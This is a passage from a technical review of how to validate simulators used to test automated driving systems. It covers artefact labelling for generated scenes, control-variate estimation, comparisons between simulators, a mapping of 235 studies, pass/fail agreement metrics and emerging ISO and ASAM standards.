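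Distance from the recorded path is therefore a useful limit for the validity domain. A team could set this limit by recording the same street twice, in neighbouring lanes, rebuilding the scene from one recording, and comparing detections in the rebuilt scene with those in the other recording. This test would not cover moving objects, which would be in different positions on the second drive.

### When the simulator generates the whole scene

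A world model is a neural network that generates the next moments of a scene from the previous ones and the car's actions. A user can request a scene such as a rainy night with a cyclist, and the other road users in it react to the car under test. Because the scene never happened, there are no real measurements to compare with the simulated output when computing a validity metric.

Validity then has to mean something weaker, which a tester can assess by checking whether the requested conditions appeared, whether the events are physically plausible, and whether the car's own software or a simulation fault caused the failure. For example, a car that brakes hard because a pedestrian steps out has reacted to a plausible danger, but if it brakes because the map is missing a piece of road, the event is a simulator artefact and is not evidence about the car's safety.

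Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose a ledger in which every simulated run receives one of these labels:

| Label | Does it count as evidence? |
|---|---|
| Valid failure of the driving system | Yes |
| Valid dangerous event without a confirmed failure | Yes |
| Valid safe run | Yes, for showing which situations the tests have covered |
| Repeat of a known failure | Once |
| Requested conditions did not appear | No |
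| Artefact or otherwise invalid | No |

The ledger was applied to 1,219 events from TeraSim, which generates dangerous traffic situations in the traffic simulator SUMO. It classified 230 as valid failures, 299 as valid dangerous events and 690 (57%) as artefacts. There were 230 collisions and 989 cases of hard braking, so it seems that every collision counted as valid and all the artefacts were hard braking. Counting every event as a finding would have more than doubled the apparent evidence.

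The study then compared ways of choosing 100 of these events for closer study. Choosing only for variety gave 17 valid failures and 58 artefacts. Choosing only by risk gave 100 valid failures but covered few kinds of situation. The WM-Cov method gave 99 valid failures, no artefacts and almost as much variety as choosing for variety alone. This result is weaker evidence for WM-Cov than it seems, because the method penalises events with a high artefact risk, and that risk score depends on the labels. WM-Cov would do worse with less reliable labels.

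Labelling the events requires judgement. In a check of 141 events, the initial and reviewed labels matched exactly in only 41%, mostly because of disputes over what counts as a repeat. The check found no errors in identifying artefacts, but the authors did the reviewing themselves.

The 57% comes from a traffic simulator, so it does not apply to neural world models. For those, Cui and colleagues tested a different problem, whether requested runs finish. They used the DriveArena platform, in which a neural network called WorldDreamer generates the camera images, and requested 360 runs with two driving systems, two durations and six descriptions of the conditions. Of these, 304 ran in full and 56 only in part. At 5 seconds, 174 of 180 runs were complete, compared with 130 of 180 at 7.5 seconds.

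In one group of 15 incomplete runs, the driving system produced no response. Without the ledger, a tester might have counted these runs as collision-free. The study did not assess how realistic the images were or how many failures were artefacts, so the proportion of false findings from a neural world model is still unknown.

A failure found this way is also specific to the driving system tested. If a different planner enters the same scene, the other road users react differently and the danger may not arise. Cui and colleagues therefore advise regenerating the situation for each planner.

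### Using a simulator that is known to be wrong

Teams can learn something from an inaccurate simulator if they have real drives to correct it. An early approach was to trust the simulator only near recorded drives. Wagner's 2020 dissertation, *Efficient Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems through Virtual Testing*, re-simulated real test drives, checked the simulation against them, and then varied the scenario. This assumes that a simulation that agrees with a real drive will also be accurate in similar scenarios. The two speeds in the highway example are only 10 km/h apart, so a team has to choose carefully how far to vary the scenario when the test is close to a collision.

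*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses control variates, a statistical technique that corrects an average from a few hard-to-obtain measurements with many that are easier to obtain. Suppose a team has 100 real drives through intersections, and the closest distance to another vehicle was 10.0 m on average. The simulator's average is 10.5 m for the same drives and 9.7 m for 1,000 further drives. The 100 drives were apparently easier than usual, so the team should lower its estimate. With a weight β of 0.9, the corrected average is 10.0 + 0.9 × (9.7 − 10.5) = 9.28 m.

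In general, with n real drives that have a simulated twin and k drives that exist only in simulation, the estimate is

μ = (1/n) · Σ (Fᵢ − β·Gᵢ) + (1/k) · Σ β·G′ⱼ

where F is the real value, G its simulated twin and G′ a value from the additional simulations. If the simulator overestimated every distance by 2 m, both simulated averages would rise by 2 m and the result would not change. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate, as long as its values rise and fall with the real ones. With the best choice of β, the variance, a measure of the estimate's random error, is

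Var(μ) = (Var(F)/n) · ( 1 − k/(k+n) · ρ² )

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated values. Even with unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance by at most 81%, and a correlation of 0.5 by at most 25%.

Luo and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, tested whether adding simulated drives makes estimates from real drives more precise. Their simulator rebuilds recorded drives with a neural network. To estimate the closest distance at intersections, they used 138 real drives, each with a simulated twin, and 781 additional simulated drives. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and the variance of the estimate was 82.9% lower than with the 138 real drives alone. Without the simulator, they would have needed 807 real drives for the same precision. In the other three comparisons, the variance fell by 70 to 82%.

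For a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real speed errors was only 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%. A small neural network that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed raised the correlation to 0.62. But the variance still fell by only about 6%, partly because the team had to use some of the 200 paired runs for training.

The method depends on several assumptions:

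- **Representative drives.** The real and simulated drives have to be random samples of the driving the team wants to describe. Test teams usually collect difficult situations on purpose, and the result is then an average for difficult situations.
- **Averages.** An average closest distance of 9.3 m says little about the one drive in a million that ends in a crash. If none of the 138 drives includes a collision, the team can't estimate how well simulated collisions match real ones.
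- **The same software.** The pairs must come from the driving software that the team wants to assess. After a major update, the old correlation may no longer hold.

The high correlation at intersections may also be largely due to the type of simulator, which started from recordings of the same drives. A world model that generates its own scenes has no matching recordings, so the method can't be applied to it directly.

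### Comparing several simulators

If a team has no real drives for a situation, it can run the test in two or more simulators. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), which maps 235 studies of the subject, cites studies showing that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system, and that repeated runs in one simulator can also differ.

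If two simulators disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Agreement is harder to interpret because both may have the same fault. Suppose each simulator wrongly passes 10% of dangerous test cases. If their errors are independent, both pass only 1% of these cases. If they have the same fault, such as not modelling lens glare, both wrongly pass the same 10%, and the second simulator adds nothing. Simulators often share faults because many use the same vehicle models, 3D objects or simplifications.

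Requiring a pass in both simulators also causes more false alarms. If each wrongly fails 10% of safe cases and the errors are independent, 19% of safe cases fail in at least one.

Before comparing simulators, a team has to know how much each one's results vary between runs, as they did in the race-car simulations described earlier. If a car fails in 20% of runs, a single run has an 80% chance of passing, and ten runs have about an 11% chance of all passing. If a car fails 3 of 10 runs in one simulator and 5 of 10 in another, the difference may be due to chance.

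Test cases on which simulators disagree are good ones to repeat on a track, because each disagreement reveals a fault in at least one simulator. But a team that repeats only those cases will miss the faults its simulators share, so it should also repeat a random sample of the cases on which they agree.

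## Why no single validity metric covers all models

Engineers measure the error of a vehicle model in m/s², that of a radar model in decibels and that of an emulated control unit in milliseconds. With one metric for all of them, a team could compare whole test benches, and a computer could choose between them without expert help. But "one metric" can mean one formula, one acceptance threshold, or one procedure that each team uses to find its own formula and threshold.

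Schütt and colleagues show the difference between a formula and a threshold with post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. The formula subtracts two times and might give 3 s. Whether 3 s is safe depends on a threshold, 1.5 s in their example, which has to come from outside the formula.

### One formula for every output

The area metric is nearly universal because it works for any single number, such as a peak acceleration, the execution time of a task or the number of lidar points on a pedestrian. However, some outputs are hard to reduce to a single number. A lane change produces a few curves, and engineers know from long experience which peaks matter. A camera image has two million pixels, and any single number calculated from it leaves out most of the information.

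Suppose a real and a simulated lidar both measure 40 points on a pedestrian, at the same average distance. The area metric is zero for both quantities. If all the simulated points are on the legs, a detector that relies on the outline of the head and shoulders may miss the pedestrian in the simulation. Comparing the average height of the points would reveal the error, but the tester has to think of making that comparison.

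A team can combine several errors by dividing each by its own threshold and reporting the largest result. A vehicle model that is 0.2 m/s² off, with a threshold of 0.3 m/s², scores 0.67. A radar model that is 2 dB off, with a threshold of 1 dB, scores 2 and fails because its score is above 1. This formula works for every element on the bench, whatever its unit, but the team still has to decide how much error is acceptable for each one when it sets the thresholds.

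A general confidence percentage would not help either, because it could mean several things. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their 2026 mapping of the field that it could describe an estimate of the real car's performance, the probability that a simulation and a physical test give the same verdict, or the maturity of the validation process. A test bench could do well on one of these and badly on another.

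### One threshold for every purpose

According to *How to Build Valid and Credible Simulation Models* (Law, 2022), people can use a valid model to make decisions similar to those they would make if they could experiment with the real system. A model can therefore be valid for one decision and invalid for another, which is a reason not to apply one validity threshold to all models.

Suppose a simulation adds 2 m to every stopping distance. In reality, version A of the driving software stops 1 m short of a pedestrian and version B stops 3 m short. In the simulation, A hits the pedestrian and B stops 1 m short. The simulation correctly shows that B brakes better, but it wrongly shows A failing the test, so no single threshold for the error in stopping distance suits both uses.

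Sargent (2015), in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, asks modellers to judge validity separately for every question and every set of conditions. A model that is too inaccurate under one set is invalid, while good results under many sets do not guarantee good results everywhere. Balci, in *Principles of Verification, Validation, Quality Assurance, and Certification of M&S Applications*, describes a traffic simulation that finds the best timing for the lights at a junction in the evening rush hour. It may not be accurate enough for the morning, when the main flow could run the other way.

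Even for one purpose, the acceptable error depends on how close a test comes to its pass/fail limit. If a model's distances to other cars are off by up to 0.3 m, and the car fails the test if it touches anything, a simulated pass is certain only when the closest simulated distance is more than 0.3 m. In a catalogue of ordinary traffic with closest distances spread evenly between 0 and 6 m, 5% of the verdicts would be uncertain. In a catalogue of near-collisions with closest distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 m, 60% would be. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest leaving such verdicts unresolved and using them to decide where more measurements or physical tests are most useful.

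A threshold also trades off two kinds of mistake. Balci distinguishes rejecting a sound simulation, which raises costs, from accepting an unsound one, which can be catastrophic. A stricter threshold keeps out more bad models but also rejects more good ones. Measurements alone cannot determine how many good models a company should reject to keep out one bad one, because the answer also depends on the money and lives at stake.

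These arguments rule out a threshold that ignores the purpose, but a general rule could take the purpose as an input. For lane keeping, Riedmaier and colleagues subtracted the model's error from the simulated distance to the lane marking and used the legal limit in place of the threshold. Their rule could work for any test whose pass/fail criterion has the same unit as the model's error.

A general rule that compares a model's error with the test's pass/fail limit doesn't work for a radar model that is 3 dB too weak, because no driving test has a limit in decibels. The loss in detection distance follows from physics and is about 16% for a given object. But how much later the car then brakes depends on the tracking and planning software, so the delay may change with the next software version. Such a rule is therefore most realistic for elements whose output directly decides the verdict, such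 as vehicle models.

Balci and Sargent seem to disagree about whether accuracy can be quantified because they are assessing different things. Balci, who is concerned with the quality of a simulation as a whole, places its accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100 but holds that nobody can quantify the degree, so assessors have to use words such as "very good". Sargent wants modellers to specify the required accuracy as a number in almost all cases, but this refers to the error of particular outputs. For confidence in a whole model, Sargent also draws only qualitative curves.

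Sargent wrote in 2015 that the question of how to determine the minimum accuracy a model needs "has received little attention", which suggests that neglect is part of the problem.

### What 235 studies measured

The mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows which errors researchers have looked at. They searched a database of scientific literature in May 2026 for work on automated driving, testing, and the difference between simulation and reality. Of 4,195 publications, 235 met their criteria. They sorted most of the metrics in these studies into four families:

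| Family | Studies | Most common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and perception | 107 | Detection accuracy or rate (30) |
| Driving behaviour and paths | 96 | Speed (36) |
| Vehicle dynamics | 37 | Acceleration (17) |
| Safety outcomes | 34 | Collision rate (26) |

Only 61 studies used metrics from two or more families, nine used at least three, and three used all four.

The first column of numbers does not show that researchers have validated sensor models better than vehicle models. Engineers already have ISO procedures for vehicle dynamics, so there may be less reason to publish new work on it. The numbers count publications, several of which may use the same method or data.

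The last column is more informative. It shows that the most common sensor measure appears in 28% of the sensor studies, while acceleration appears in 46% of the vehicle-dynamics studies. This fits the view that sensor researchers have not settled on a measure. But the comparison is rough, because acceleration is a quantity that engineers can compare in many ways, whereas some of the sensor measures, such as average precision, are specific formulas.

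The mapping also shows that some parts of a test bench receive little attention. Although 88 studies simulated the control unit or its software, only two studies modelled the timing of the computing hardware. One calibrated it against measurements of a real processor, and the other added artificial delays. Localisation, the car's estimate of its own position, was simulated in 82 studies, but none addressed it as their main aspect of the gap between simulation and reality. That result depends partly on how the reviewers sorted the studies, since they listed localisation as a research target in seven.

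A low count does not prove that nobody has done the work, because the search covered only peer-reviewed publications in English from 2018 onwards. It left out industrial reports, where a supplier would be most likely to document the timing of its control units. The classification also involved judgement. Three reviewers independently classified ten studies with an agreement of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, but they then divided most of the remaining studies among themselves.

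Lambertenghi and colleagues also did not record which studies traced a sensor error through to the test verdict. A study can report image quality, braking and collisions without testing whether one affected another. A study with a single metric that deliberately changes one error and observes the effect on the verdict may be stronger evidence.

### Gaps that more work could close

One practical obstacle to a general metric is the lack of reference data for dangerous and rare situations. According to Law, a model of a neighbourhood bank is relatively easy to validate because people can watch the bank closely, but a model of a naval weapons system in 2035 is almost impossible to validate completely because nobody knows where the battle will be or what weapons the enemy will have. In driving tests, reference data are similarly much easier to collect for a lane change on a dry proving ground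 than for a child running into the road in freezing fog. Sargent considers high confidence in a model usually impossible if nobody can collect data on the real system.

Even when a team can stage the situation, it needs many runs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the tests passed in simulation would fail in reality, it has to repeat 299 of them, chosen at random, with the real car and see no failures. At half an hour each, this takes about 150 hours for one version of the software.

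According to Sargent, the available data often violate the assumptions of statistical tests, which usually require independent, normally distributed measurements. For example, successive radar frames of the same car are not independent. Sargent gives this and the shortage of data as reasons why people still mostly compare graphs.

Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether a metric that worked for one research group works for another group's sensor. Of the 235 studies in the mapping, 188 reported no public code, data or other material, and only seven reported a public dataset. Balci warns that developers sometimes withhold material from independent assessors because they fear for their reputation and future funding, and recommends that whoever pays for the simulation set the rules for cooperation.

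Sensor researchers also have no agreed set of test scenes covering radar, lidar and cameras together, whereas vehicle-dynamics engineers can all run the same sine-with-dwell manoeuvre. Elster proposes the radar experiments described earlier as a basis for standard tests. A fixed set of scenes would make results comparable, but developers would have an incentive to tune their models to those scenes. Euro NCAP tries to prevent such tuning by picking test conditions at random.

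The lack of a rule for combining the validity of parts may be the hardest problem to solve. Balci notes that tolerable errors in the parts can add up to an intolerable error in the whole. If three elements each shift the simulated gap to another car by 0.2 m, the total error is 0.6 m when all the errors point the same way, about 0.35 m (root mean square) when they are random and independent, and less when they tend to cancel out. A rule that always assumed 0.6 m would reject many good benches, and a less strict rule would require knowing how the errors are related, which teams rarely measure.

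In 2021, Schütt and colleagues knew of no established way to validate coupled models. In 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues still listed the question as open and proposed experiments that vary errors one at a time and then together. These experiments would show when errors reinforce each other, but they may not lead to a general rule, because even a tiny combined error can make the driving software choose a different manoeuvre.

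### Counting matching verdicts

The best candidate for a general metric may be the share of tests in which the simulation and the real car get the same verdict. It works for any bench or sensor, and it follows from Law's definition of a valid model as one that supports the same decisions as the real system.

A single percentage can still mislead. Suppose a team runs 100 test cases both ways:

| | Real car passes | Real car fails |
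|---|---|---|
| **Simulation passes** | 90 | 6 |
| **Simulation fails** | 2 | 2 |

The simulated and real verdicts agree in 92 of 100 cases. A program that passed the car every time without simulating anything would agree just as often, because the real car passed 92 times. The simulation found only two of the eight real failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for shared collections of paired runs that report the full table and separate routine cases from those near the pass/fail limit.

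Even a perfect simulation would not match the real car's pass/fail result every time. If the real car fails a certain test in 30% of runs, two real runs get the same verdict only 58% of the time, so a team has to know how often real runs agree with each other before it judges the simulation. Agreement can also hide errors, as in tests at Daimler Truck, where the pass/fail results matched even though the simulated truck braked too early. The level of agreement may also change when developers change the driving software.

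There is little evidence so far. Only eight of the 235 studies in the mapping reported pass/fail or disengagement rates (how often the system hands control back or the driver takes over).

Conformal prediction could also suit any simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues mention it as one way to turn paired runs into an error margin. A team compares 99 simulated drives with the matching real drives, sorts the errors in the closest distance from smallest to largest and takes the 95th. If that error is 0.4 m, the real distance in the next drive will be within 0.4 m of the simulated one with a probability of at least 95%. The method requires no assumption about why the simulator is wrong, so it can cover lidar errors as well as tyre errors.

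The guarantee holds only if the next drive comes from the same mix of situations as the 99 drives. It is also an average over all drives. If 90% of drives are routine and the margin always holds in them, it can fail in half of the remaining, dangerous drives and still hold in 95% of all drives.

### A common procedure

A shared procedure is easier to achieve than a shared formula or threshold, and a general one already exists. Sargent recommends eight steps:

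1. Agree with the sponsors, and if possible the users, on who decides whether the model is valid and which techniques to use.
2. Specify the acceptable error for each important output.
3. Test the assumptions behind the model.
4. Have experts review the concept of each new version.
5. Explore how each version behaves.
6. Compare at least the final version with the real system under several sets of conditions.
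7. Document the work.
8. Schedule later reviews if people will keep using the model.

These steps suit a model of a bank as well as a model of a lidar because the team sets the number in step 2. Sargent puts that step before development or very early in it, but teams do not always follow this order. Law recalls a client who phoned for a five-minute explanation of how to validate a model after the client's organisation had paid consultants $500,000 for the simulation study.

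ISO is preparing ISO 11010-2, a classification of sensor models to accompany its classification of vehicle-dynamics models. The draft (ISO, 2025) covers radar, lidar, camera and ultrasonic sensors. It sorts models by their inputs and outputs and by modelling approach, which can be ideal, statistical, physical or phenomenological. The standard moved to the final-draft stage on 29 May 2026 (ISO, 2026).

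ISO's draft classification of sensor models contains no validity metric or threshold. It states that the required fidelity depends on the use case, and it leaves the choice of class to the user or to other regulations. This edition also does not classify models by specific sensor effects, so a camera model's class would not show whether it reproduces glare. ISO says it wants to make models easier to compare, because experts in different organisations develop their own methods and then struggle to exchange models. For vehicle dynamics, ISO had validation procedures for cornering by 2016 and added a classification in 2022, whereas for sensor models the classification is coming before the validation procedures.

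TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) standardise what a developer should record to show that a sensor model is credible within the simulator it runs in. An assessor should then be able to compare handbooks from two companies that follow the guidelines, even if the companies use different metrics.

ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle development and testing, is working on metrics for simulation quality in a project that started in December 2025. Participants include BMW, Mercedes-Benz, several simulation companies and research institutes. ASAM says it started the project because no standardised quality metrics exist, particularly for sensor simulation, and calls vehicle dynamics a rare exception. Khan (2026) described the situation the same way in *Measuring the unmeasurable*, a conference talk in November.

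ASAM plans a machine-readable format for exchanging quality metrics, with weights that depend on the use case. Public review is due in May 2027 and release in July 2027. The weights can change which model scores higher. For example, lidar model P might score 0.9 for the positions of its points and 0.5 for their brightness, while model Q scores 0.6 and 0.9. If positions count for 70%, as they might for detecting cars, P scores 0.78 overall and Q scores 0.69. If brightness counts for 70%, as it might for detecting lane markings, P scores 0.62 and Q scores 0.81.

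The project will not rank products. ASAM expects that authorities could use the format to set minimum criteria, but it plans to provide only example indicators, so authorities would have to choose the values themselves.
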